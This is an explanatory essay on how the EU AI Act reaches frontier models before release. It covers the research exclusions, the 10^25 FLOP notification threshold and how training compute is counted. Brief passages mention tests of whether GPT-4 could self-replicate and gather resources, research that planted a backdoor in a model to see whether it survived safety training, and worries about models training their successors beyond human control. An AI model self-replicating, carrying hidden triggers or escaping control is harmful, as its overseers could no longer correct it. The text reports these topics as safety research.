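# The EU AI Act and frontier models still in training

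## How a frontier model is built and when the AI Act begins to apply

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for companies that offer or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Some of its heaviest duties fall on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models. OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude are examples.

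Most of these duties depend on the developer first offering the model in the EU, which happens late in development. By then the model has existed for months, and its developer has trained it, tested it and in many cases had its own staff work with it. The Act excludes research and development before that point. But it requires developers to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass a certain size, which can happen before the training ends. How these two rules interact depends a good deal on what happens in the months before the model is offered.

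### From small experiments to release

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that adjusts these parameters using data. Before the main run, researchers carry out many small ones, often lasting only hours or days, to compare data mixtures, designs and settings, and to forecast how the full model will perform. For GPT-4, OpenAI used a forecasting method it calls predictable scaling. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this method could accurately forecast the finished model's performance from a small share of the compute.

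Then comes the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities. As OpenAI explains in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT models learn at this stage to predict the next word in a huge collection of text from the internet, and out of that one exercise comes the ability to answer questions, do arithmetic and classify things. For a frontier model the run takes weeks or months. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins on the first day of this run, and whatever the developer later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The small experiments fall outside it. (The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.)

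Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The total, called training compute, grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second. It would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act's strictest duties for models presumptively apply. A run ten times as large would take the same cluster more than nine months, which is one reason developers keep building bigger clusters.

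Pre-training produces a model that continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly, and post-training makes it usable. For GPT-4, human trainers first wrote model answers, and OpenAI tuned the parameters so that GPT-4 imitated them. The trainers then ranked several of GPT-4's answers to the same request from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer, and then used a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust GPT-4 to score well on that prediction. OpenAI also added a reward signal from a GPT-4 classifier, which checked answers against a written rubric and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones.

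Post-training changes the model's parameters, so it is training too. OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, yet the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes retraining the model on what testers found afterwards. "Finished training" can therefore mean little more than the end of the main run. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models*, the alignment work on GPT-4, the part of post-training that makes a model safer and more obedient, took six months.

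OpenAI tested GPT-4 while building it. It had already tried out checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, when it began recruiting outside specialists in August 2022. More than 50 eventually looked for weaknesses in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. One group, the Alignment Research Center, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. In preliminary experiments, the versions it tested were ineffective at this, but it had not yet tested the final version. OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023. It released GPT-4 on 14 March, according to the survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023).

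According to OpenAI, the early version with few safeguards carried greater risks in areas such as planning attacks and finding sellers of illegal goods, and the launch version behaved much more safely. Before release, a developer may therefore have a model with most of the final product's ability but fewer of its safeguards.

Meanwhile, the company can use the model internally. Internal deployment means use of a model or system inside the company that developed it, whether or not outsiders ever get access. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2026), gives the example of GPT-4, which it says was available inside OpenAI for about six months before its public release. OpenAI itself reports only that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. This shows that staff had access to the model, but not how many used it or for what.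 The two accounts probably describe the same six months.

The stages are even less distinct for newer models. In a report quoted by Pistillo, Anthropic says it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, for provisional use throughout late-stage training, and that uptake grew. Anthropic also reports substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before release, and OpenAI mentions internal use of a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5. Employees may therefore be using a model while its parameters are still changing.

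A company can keep a model to itself for a few weeks or permanently, as there is no technical limit. It may use the model for ordinary office work or to design and train its successor. Outsiders know little about this internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies organise internal deployment and treats it as a governance problem in itself.

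### A law about products

The Act builds on the EU's product-safety law. Under such law, a manufacturer can build and break prototypes in its own workshop, and its duties as the product's maker begin when the product goes to customers. The European Commission's published answers to questions about the Act explain that an AI system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, as in existing product-safety law, and that the provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before it reaches the market. The Act also uses the vocabulary of product safety. Its 68 definitions, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 3* page, include the recall and withdrawal of an AI system but not a training run.

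When the AI Act begins to apply depends mostly on two events, placing on the market and putting into service. Placing on the market means making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, either to a customer or for the provider's own use. Because this definition covers only systems, a model on its own can be placed on the market but not put into service.

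*Article 2*, which sets the Act's scope, likewise covers providers who place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, and providers who place general-purpose AI models on that market, wherever they are based. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, changed other paragraphs of the article but not this rule.

Release can take many forms. In the guidelines the European Commission lists, among others:

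- access through an application programming interface, the channel by which other companies' software sends requests to a model;
- upload to a public repository for download;
- a cloud service, or a copy on a customer's own machines;
- a chatbot on the web, or a mobile app, with the model inside it.

If a customer builds a non-EU developer's model into a system and offers that system in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market too, and normally regards the original developer as its provider. The customer becomes the provider only if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU.

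The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. ChatGPT is a system that has run on the model GPT-4. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that screens job applications, down to minimal-risk systems. These levels depend on a system's purpose, but a frontier model at the start of pre-training has no particular purpose yet.

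The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Because nobody can list every task, the European Commission uses as an indicator whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model can meet this indicator without being general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside the definition because its task is too narrow.

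Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, follow a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The capability threshold therefore rises as the field advances, and using more than 10^25 FLOP in training only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include help with chemical or biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware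 they run on against intruders.

The provider is the person or body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, *and* places it on the market or, for a system, puts it into service under its own name. Read literally, this means that a company halfway through pre-training a model it has offered to nobody is not yet that model's provider. The European Commission nevertheless calls companies in this position providers in its guidelines, and much of the legal difficulty with training runs stems from this mismatch.

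The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. It has no legal standing apart from the European Commission, since the Act defines references to the Office as references to the Commission. National authorities deal with most AI systems, but only the Commission enforces the duties of model providers. The Office monitors compliance and conducts investigations. It also helped organise the Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they meet those duties. The Commission also encourages "close informal cooperation" between providers and the Office while a model is in training, though providers can decline.

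### When the model duties began

The Act took effect in steps. Four dates matter for models.

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force, with no model duties yet in application |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, including by fines |
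| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, companies had duties that nobody could enforce. The European Commission could already decide which models counted as systemic-risk models, but it could not fine a provider that ignored the rules. In its guidelines, the Commission said that the duties still applied and that from August 2026 it would fine providers that were not fully compliant by then.

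The extra time until 2027 applies only to models that were already on the market. A model still in training on 2 August 2025 does not qualify, even if most of the work was complete. If companies in this situation foresaw difficulties complying, the European Commission asked them to tell the AI Office how and when they would do so. It promised particular consideration to companies that had never placed a systemic-risk model on the market, so that they could still release on time.

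By October 2026, the duties apply and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for two months. Most of the requirements still concern release, which comes late in a model's development. GPT-4 launched publicly about seven months after its main training ended, and that doesn't include the pre-training run itself. What can the Commission learn, demand or forbid between the first day of pre-training and release?

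## 2021 to 2024: how research and development before release was left out

Whether the AI Act applies to frontier models still in training depends largely on a few lines of Article 2 that exclude research and development before release. These lines were not in the European Commission's draft of the Act, published on 21 April 2021. The Council, made up of member state governments, and the directly elected European Parliament each worked out their own version, and negotiators then agreed on a common text. The exclusion first appeared in a Council draft seven months after the Commission's proposal, and its wording changed considerably before it became law.

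### From the proposal to the final text

From the start, Article 2 of the Commission's proposal applied the Act to providers placing AI systems on the EU market or putting them into service there. Governments received this wording for comment in October 2021, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*. The proposal had no general exclusion for research, but the Commission mentioned research in Recital 16, on the ban on systems that manipulate people. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles. They give the lawmakers' reasons and help courts interpret the articles, but cannot override them. In Recital 16, the Commission wrote that the ban should not stifle legitimate research, as long as researchers followed recognised ethical standards and did not harm people by using such a system on them.

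The Commission's definition of a provider could also cover a company earlier in a system's development than the one in force today. It included anyone who developed a system "with a view to placing it on the market" or putting it into service, so a company halfway through a training run could have met it if a launch was planned. The company would probably have had no duties yet, since Article 2 still required the system to be placed on the market or put into service.

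Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021. On 29 November, after 18 governments had sent written comments, it circulated a partial redraft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A new Article 2(6) exempted AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, in almost the same words as the current law. A new Article 2(7) exempted other research and development, but only "in so far as such activity does not lead to or entail placing" a system on the market or putting it into service. The presidency added a recital explaining that the Act would therefore apply to a company's product-oriented research insofar as it led to a product.

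On that wording, developing an AI system for sale would have fallen within the Act. This would have made little practical difference to a frontier developer, because the same draft exempted general-purpose AI systems from all of the Act's requirements. The presidency also removed "with a view to" from the definition of a provider, so that a developer had to actually place a system on the market or put it into service to qualify. Because of this edit, a company in the middle of pre-training is not a provider today if the definition is read literally.

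A year later, after further drafts under the French and then the Czech presidency, the Council had dropped the limit on the exclusion. Article 2(7) of the version prepared for ministers, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (25 November 2022), reads: "This Regulation shall not apply to any research and development activity regarding AI systems." The Council also changed the recital to exclude product-oriented research, which the Act had previously covered. A company would have to comply once a system resulting from its research reached the market or went into service.

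In its cover note, the Council presented all this as a clarification and mentioned only systems used for the sole purpose of research and development. It gave no reason for also exempting commercial development. One practical reason to do so is that, under the 2021 wording, whether the law applied to research depended on what the company later did with the result, which the company may not know in the second month of a training run.

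Ministers adopted the Council's text on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a press release that day, the Council claimed a "delicate balance" that would boost innovation (*Council of EU*, 2022). The text provided for some requirements for general-purpose AI systems but left their application to a later Commission act. It contained none of the model duties that now exist, so the governments settled their position on research without having to consider how it would affect those duties.

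When Parliament voted in June 2023, its members agreed to exempt AI systems developed solely for scientific research and development (Science|Business, 2023). The Slovenian presidency had crossed out the Commission's sentence about not stifling legitimate research into manipulative systems, but Parliament kept it. Parliament also had its own research recital, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, a table comparing the drafts, shows next to the Council's. So neither institution entered the final negotiations wanting the Act to cover all research.

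The negotiators produced what is now Article 2(8). It is nearly as broad as the Council's exclusion, but it covers research, testing and development only before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. It also applies to AI models, which the Council's version did not mention. Developers must follow other EU law during this work, and the Act still applies to testing in real-world conditions. The AI Omnibus of 2026 changed neither this paragraph nor Article 2(6), as the current text of *Article 2* shows.

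### The final wording

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, including their output, specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of ...". Pistillo (2025) reads this exemption narrowly in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum that had not yet been reviewed. On this reading, "specifically" suggests that the developer must have built the model for research from the outset, and must then also use it for research. "Sole" rules out any second purpose.

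Under Recital 25 (AI Act Explorer), an AI system used for research remains subject to the Act unless scientific research is its only purpose. A commercial chatbot is therefore not exempt just because a chemist uses it. Hacker and colleagues (2023, cited in Pistillo) argue that the exemption probably ends with any public release, because a product open to everyone hardly has science as its only purpose.

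Even this narrow clause is unclear in places. In Recital 109, the lawmakers wanted to exempt people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, which suggests that research use alone might be enough. Pistillo thinks this conflicts with Article 2(6) and that the article prevails. He leaves open how the law applies if a laboratory puts a general-purpose model, which does not qualify for the exemption, inside a research tool that does. The question arises because Article 2(6) covers systems "or" models.

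Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development activity that takes place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion covers the activity rather than the model, and it depends only on timing. The developer doesn't need a scientific purpose, and Recital 25 makes this clear by including product-oriented research.

Pistillo points out that Article 2(8) is less of an exception than it looks, because the Act's general scope already depends on the same two events, a system or model being placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(8) does make it harder to argue that a duty with a longer reach also covers development.

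Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Such a model therefore cannot be a systemic-risk model either, however capable it is. This fits badly with the notification duty, which can arise while a model is still in training.

Under Recital 97 too, the model duties should apply once a provider has placed the model on the market. But its exception is narrower, covering models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, while Article 3(63) does not include the word "sole". The difference matters when staff also use an unreleased model for ordinary office work. That model would fall outside the recital's exception, but under the article's wording the company could argue that it was also still developing the model. The EU's Court of Justice has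 held that a recital may help interpret a rule, so the stricter reading has a fair chance, though the recital's sentence on purely internal processes complicates the matter.

### What the exclusion leaves in place

The research exclusion exempts research and development from the AI Act but not from other laws. A company that trains a model on personal data, for instance, must follow EU data-protection law from the start.

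The exclusion for research and development before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which roughly means trying a system on people outside the laboratory. The Council's 2022 text provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under an authority's direct supervision. It also allowed real-world tests without such supervision, subject to conditions and safeguards. Article 60 now sets the rules for testing high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions outside sandboxes.

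This limit changes little for a frontier training run. Pre-training takes place in a data centre and has no human subjects. The work of the outside specialists who probed GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release was closer to laboratory testing. An AI agent that a developer tests with live internet access is a harder case, since its actions can affect people who never agreed to take part. But even if such a test falls outside the exclusion, an authority can object only if the developer has broken a rule. Article 60 could be that rule only if the agent counts as high-risk, which is unlikely if it has no particular purpose.

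Under Recital 25, the exclusion for research and development does not affect a developer's obligation to comply when it places the resulting system on the market or puts it into service. This gives the Act some indirect influence over training, because a developer that kept no records during the run will struggle to write the required documentation and training summary. A sensible developer therefore prepares for these duties early. The duties never arise if it abandons the model before anyone has used it.

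### Borrowing a line from chemicals law

The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research. To separate them, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some of its duties.

Under REACH, scientific research and development means experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance describes it as work at laboratory scale. Conditions are controlled if there are measures to minimise the exposure of people and the environment to the substance, for example letting only qualified staff handle it and collecting the waste. Product-oriented research is scientific development connected with a product or the further development of a substance. The agency's examples include scaling up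 a production process in a pilot plant.

Pistillo derives two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose, and applies them to AI research. Research on model organisms passes both. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw so that they can study it. In one experiment, researchers built a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour) into a model, then checked whether the backdoor survived safety training.

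Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, often passes too. For example, OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their parameters to zero, which made the remaining computations easier to tell apart. Pistillo gives two examples of product-oriented work: reinforcement learning methods that patch weaknesses in current systems, and techniques for using graphics chips more efficiently.

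The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Pistillo concedes. Many scientific projects are very large without being product development. For example, the ATLAS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider listed around 3,000 authors on its paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson. Advanced AI may support projects of this size, which the EU may well want to encourage. A tonne also has no obvious counterpart in AI research. Training compute would be the natural candidate, but the Act sets no compute limit for scientific work.

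Purpose is hard to determine for a different reason. A new learning method may begin as general science and later become the design of the next commercial model. Van Eecke and Regenhardt (2024), whom Pistillo cites, doubt whether the exemption applies to a project with both scientific and practical uses. REACH does not settle which of the two tests should prevail when they conflict.

Finck (2025) instead looks to EU data-protection law, where scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, regardless of scale. If a court preferred this meaning to the one in REACH, Article 2(6) could cover much more of what AI companies do, although the words "specifically" and "sole" would still make it hard for most commercial models to qualify.

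### A commercial training run under these clauses

Article 2(6) does not exempt a large model that a company pre-trains to sell through a chatbot and an application programming interface. The exemption applies only if science is the model's sole purpose, and this model is also meant for sale, even if the company's scientists learn a great deal from the training run. Pistillo's two tests give the same result, because the run is vast and serves a product.

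Article 2(8) fits a commercial pre-training run much better than Article 2(6) does. Pre-training is a development activity, the model is not yet on the market, and the plan to sell it makes no difference. The difficult boundary between science and product development hardly matters for such a run. It matters when a company builds a model purely to do AI research in-house and never sells it. If that research counts as scientific, Article 2(6) could keep the model outside the Act even after the company starts using it. Article 2(8) stops applying at that point if internal use counts as putting the model into service.

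It is less settled how much of a training run Article 2(8) excludes from the Act. Pistillo divides the work before deployment into experimentation and planning, pre-training, and post-training, and finds it unclear whether the exclusion covers all three or only some. In his conclusion, he gives experimentation and planning as examples of excluded work. Van Eecke and Regenhardt likewise find it "difficult to assess" when research, testing and development come within the Act.

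The wording favours the broad reading, in which pre-training is exempt. Article 2(8) exempts "any" development activity, and pre-training is the largest. Recital 25 does not distinguish between stages either. The main counterargument comes from the European Commission, which counts a model's lifecycle from the start of pre-training and attaches duties to it.

Post-training makes it harder to say when the Article 2(8) exclusion ends. Lawyers dispute whether staff use of unfinished snapshots, as with Claude Opus 4.6, amounts to putting a system into service. If it does, the exclusion may end before the training does. Further training of a model already on sale is more clearly outside the exclusion, because the model has already been placed on the market. But a company that starts a new pre-training run for its next model can rely on Article 2(8) again, even if its older models have been on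 the market for years.

### Should the Act have covered development?

Lawmakers explained the exclusion at the start of Recital 25, writing that the Act should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. The Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022 included only the last two reasons, and the final text added innovation.

Freedom of science is a good argument for Article 2(6), which protects work done for the sake of knowledge, but a much weaker one for letting a company train a commercial model outside the Act. Lawmakers have to justify that on grounds of innovation instead. A developer tries many designs and discards most of them, so regulating each attempt would take time and money without protecting any customer. The EU treaties also commit the Union to strengthening its science and technology and making its industry more competitive, a goal that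 Pistillo cites in connection with AI-assisted research.

Boine and Rolnick (2025), whom Pistillo also cites, emphasise that the Act is rooted in product-safety law, which may be another reason it left out research and development before release. Such law protects the people who buy and use products, and a product has no buyers or users before it is released. It also gives companies a reasonably clear date on which their duties begin, which the Council's 2021 wording did not.

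This approach assumes that an unfinished product can do little harm outside the company developing it, and critics of the AI companies doubt that this is true of frontier models. In March 2023, three months before Parliament's vote, a group of scientists and AI executives called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments. According to Science|Business, they warned of an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy" ever more powerful systems. They objected to development as well as release, and a law that takes effect at release does not address their objection to development.

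Davidson (2025) and Eth and Davidson (2025), both included in Pistillo's survey of these concerns, have since raised a more specific worry. If companies use their best models to design and train the next ones, capabilities might rise so quickly that people could no longer understand or control the result. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief scientist of Anthropic, described the decision to let AI systems train themselves as "the ultimate risk" in a 2025 interview with *The Guardian*. A company could do this without putting a product on the market. The lawmakers also knew of the danger, since Recital 110 lists models training other models among the possible systemic risks.

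These warnings mostly concern what a company does with a capable model before release, and they give weaker support for regulating the whole training run. In the first weeks of pre-training, a model can do very little and normally cannot access anything outside the training cluster. Theft becomes a risk somewhat later, once the parameters are worth stealing, but it is doubtful that the Act's security duties apply by then.

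By late post-training, a company may have the most capable model in the world, with staff already giving it real work. Lawmakers could have ended the exclusion at some point during development, for instance when a model first shows a dangerous capability in testing. Article 2(8) sets no such point, so it treats a nearly finished frontier model that nobody has yet put to use the same as a small experiment.

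## 2023 to 2025: the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the duty to notify

The Act contains one threshold that a developer can reach during a training run, 10^25 FLOP. The duty to notify the European Commission depends on this threshold and can arise before the run starts.

### A threshold agreed in late 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal and the Council's 2022 text had no compute threshold. Parliament's June 2023 version imposed duties on "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models, regardless of their size. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and wanted codes of conduct instead. In December 2023 the negotiators settled on two tiers, with light duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most advanced. Algolia's *Article 52a*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, already has the test for the upper tier in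 nearly its final wording, under which any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to that tier.

Training compute is a crude measure of what a model can do, as the European Commission admits in its guidelines, but companies can estimate it fairly easily. They can also do so before training starts, because they have to decide on the size of the cluster and the length of the run in advance. Benchmark scores are not available until there is a model to test.

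In a *General FAQ* of late 2024, the Commission said that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, the Commission places models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class at around this scale, although their developers have not published exact figures. The article also cites the Austrian regulator RTR's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. So the negotiators set the threshold just below the best models of the time. US President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, probably above every model then on sale.

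### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The 10^25 figure in Article 51(2) only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example if algorithms become more efficient. It does so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure.

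According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, a company can contest the presumption by arguing in its notice that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof. It would usually argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission wants this supported by benchmark results, or by forecasts if the model does not exist yet. The Commission also strongly advises companies to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and the tools they expect it to use.

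The Commission will not accept a company's planned mitigations as a reason to leave a highly capable model out of the systemic-risk class, since the model still poses the risk that the mitigations are supposed to reduce.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission intends to reject the company's arguments, it must first send the company a draft of its decision and hear its reply. After a rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the stricter duties end when the company learns of the decision, but the company must notify again if the facts change substantially.

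The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice and considers how far it exceeds the threshold. A company planning a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore find it much easier to rebut the presumption in 2026 than it would have in 2023, but a company whose model is at fifty times the threshold has almost no chance of rebutting it.

The Commission can also designate models itself. If it learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it can designate the model under Article 52(1), and the duties apply from when the model met the condition. Under Article 52(4), it can designate a model of any size for having equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as the number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. After this second kind of designation, the duties start only when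 the company is told of the decision. The company must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons for the request.

These powers matter most for efficient models. Article 52(1) refers to high-impact capabilities, which a company might achieve with less than 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission ties the notification duty to the requirements that create the presumption, and for now the 10^25 FLOP threshold is the only such requirement for a company training its own model. (A second compute threshold covers companies that modify someone else's systemic-risk model.) On this reading, a company that expects to match the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify anyone. Its model would still become a systemic-risk model once it matched the best models, but the Commission would have to find out some other way.

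### When the two weeks begin

Under Article 52(1), a company must notify without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". Because of this second trigger, the duty can arise during or before training. *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so companies can know before training ends that the model will pass the threshold.

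The European Commission set out a procedure for this duty in its guidelines. Since companies plan and allocate compute before the large pre-training run, they should estimate the total before starting it. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have at most two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they should closely monitor actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle, and notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25 FLOP or they learn that it will.

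The guidelines go somewhat further than Article 52(1). The article requires that it be *known* that the model will meet the requirement, while the Commission considers it enough that the company can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". Suppose a company plans to stop at 6 × 10^24 FLOP unless early results are good, in which case it will continue to 3 × 10^25. It could argue that it doesn't know whether the model will pass 10^25 until it has those results. The Commission could answer that this was likely from the start, and the recital's emphasis on planning gives the Commission some support. The question hardly arises for the largest runs, because a company that books a cluster for 5 × 10^26 FLOP already knows it will pass 10^25.

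The guidelines also do not specify how long before the run a company should estimate its compute. A company that makes the estimate the evening before training starts could claim that its two weeks to notify last until day 13 of training. But it must notify "without delay", and it presumably knew the approximate size of the run when it reserved the chips. The Commission would need the company's internal planning documents to prove it knew.

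The notice can be short. Under Article 52(1), it must include the information needed to show that the requirement has been met. According to the guidelines, this means in particular the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example 2.3 × 10^25), and an explanation of how the company calculated it, including any approximations. The guidelines do not list a start date, the location of the data centre, expected capabilities, security measures or a planned release date. A company that contests the classification has to describe its model in some detail, so the Commission may learn more at this stage about that model than about one whose developer accepts the classification.

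The Commission counts a model and all later versions built on the same pre-training run as one model, so a single notice may also have to cover them for a long time. Article 52 contains no general duty to update a notice, so a company that greatly improves a model through post-training apparently does not have to notify again.

The duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected notification within two weeks, by 16 August 2025, from every company that on 2 August had trained, was training or was planning to train a systemic-risk model for later release.

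### What counts as training compute

Under Recital 111, total training compute includes computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Based on this, the European Commission's general rule is that companies should count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and in any case all compute that directly contributes to changes in its parameters.

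Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. If the data is not publicly accessible, the company must count the compute used to generate it, including any data it discarded. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning suggests that the answers a model generates while learning from rewards count too, although the guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning in this context. If a company starts from the parameters of an existing model or merges several models, it must also add the compute that went into those models.

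Some large items don't count:

- evaluations and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward model used for GPT-4;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

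The exception for distillation could keep a capable model below the threshold. A company might train a parent model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then use 9 × 10^24 to train a smaller one that can do much of what the parent can. The compute used to generate the parent's outputs would count toward the smaller model's total if the company keeps those outputs private, but the compute used to train the parent would not, so the total could stay under 10^25. The parent would exceed the threshold, but whether the company must notify the Commission about it depends on whether the company plans to put it on the market or, if not, whether internal use is enough to trigger the duty.

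The guidelines suggest two ways of estimating the total. The first multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed it achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The second method uses the model's design. For many large language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments the model learns from. Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, so the Austrian estimate of its training compute corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

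Companies may estimate training compute by any method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A model reported at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. A company could in good faith estimate 8 × 10^24 for a model that ends up at 1.04 × 10^25, though it would have to notify once its monitoring showed that the model had crossed the threshold. The largest models are far enough above the threshold that a 30% error would not affect whether companies must notify.

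### An assumed training run, day by day

A hypothetical training run illustrates the difference between the two triggers. A company has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of the peak speed in the Commission's example. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it fixed this plan 60 days before the start of training.

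| Day of the run | Event | Compute used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before the start | The company fixes its plan and knows that it will pass 10^25 | 0 |
| 46 days before the start | Deadline for notice, counted from the plan | 0 |
| Day 0 | Pre-training begins | 0 |
| Day 2.9 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 |
| Day 16.9 | Deadline for notice, if counted only from the crossing | 5.8 × 10^25 |
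| Day 144.7 | The run ends | 5 × 10^26 |

If the two-week notice period began only when training crossed the threshold, the Commission would hear of the run by about day 17. By then the training compute would be almost six times the threshold, but the company would have done less than 12% of the planned training, and nearly 128 days would remain. Starting the period at the planning stage brings the notice forward by about nine weeks, to a time when the company could still change its plans easily.

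The planning trigger matters more for smaller runs. A cluster a tenth of the size would take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and would finish a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run on day 35. Without the words "or it becomes known that it will be met", the company could lawfully wait until day 43 to notify the Commission, eight days after the run ended. The Commission would often learn of such models only after pre-training was over.

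So for a very large run, the Commission should have at least four months' warning before pre-training ends, and post-training and testing come after that. This is plenty of time for a regulator to act, if it has the power to.

### Notice without permission

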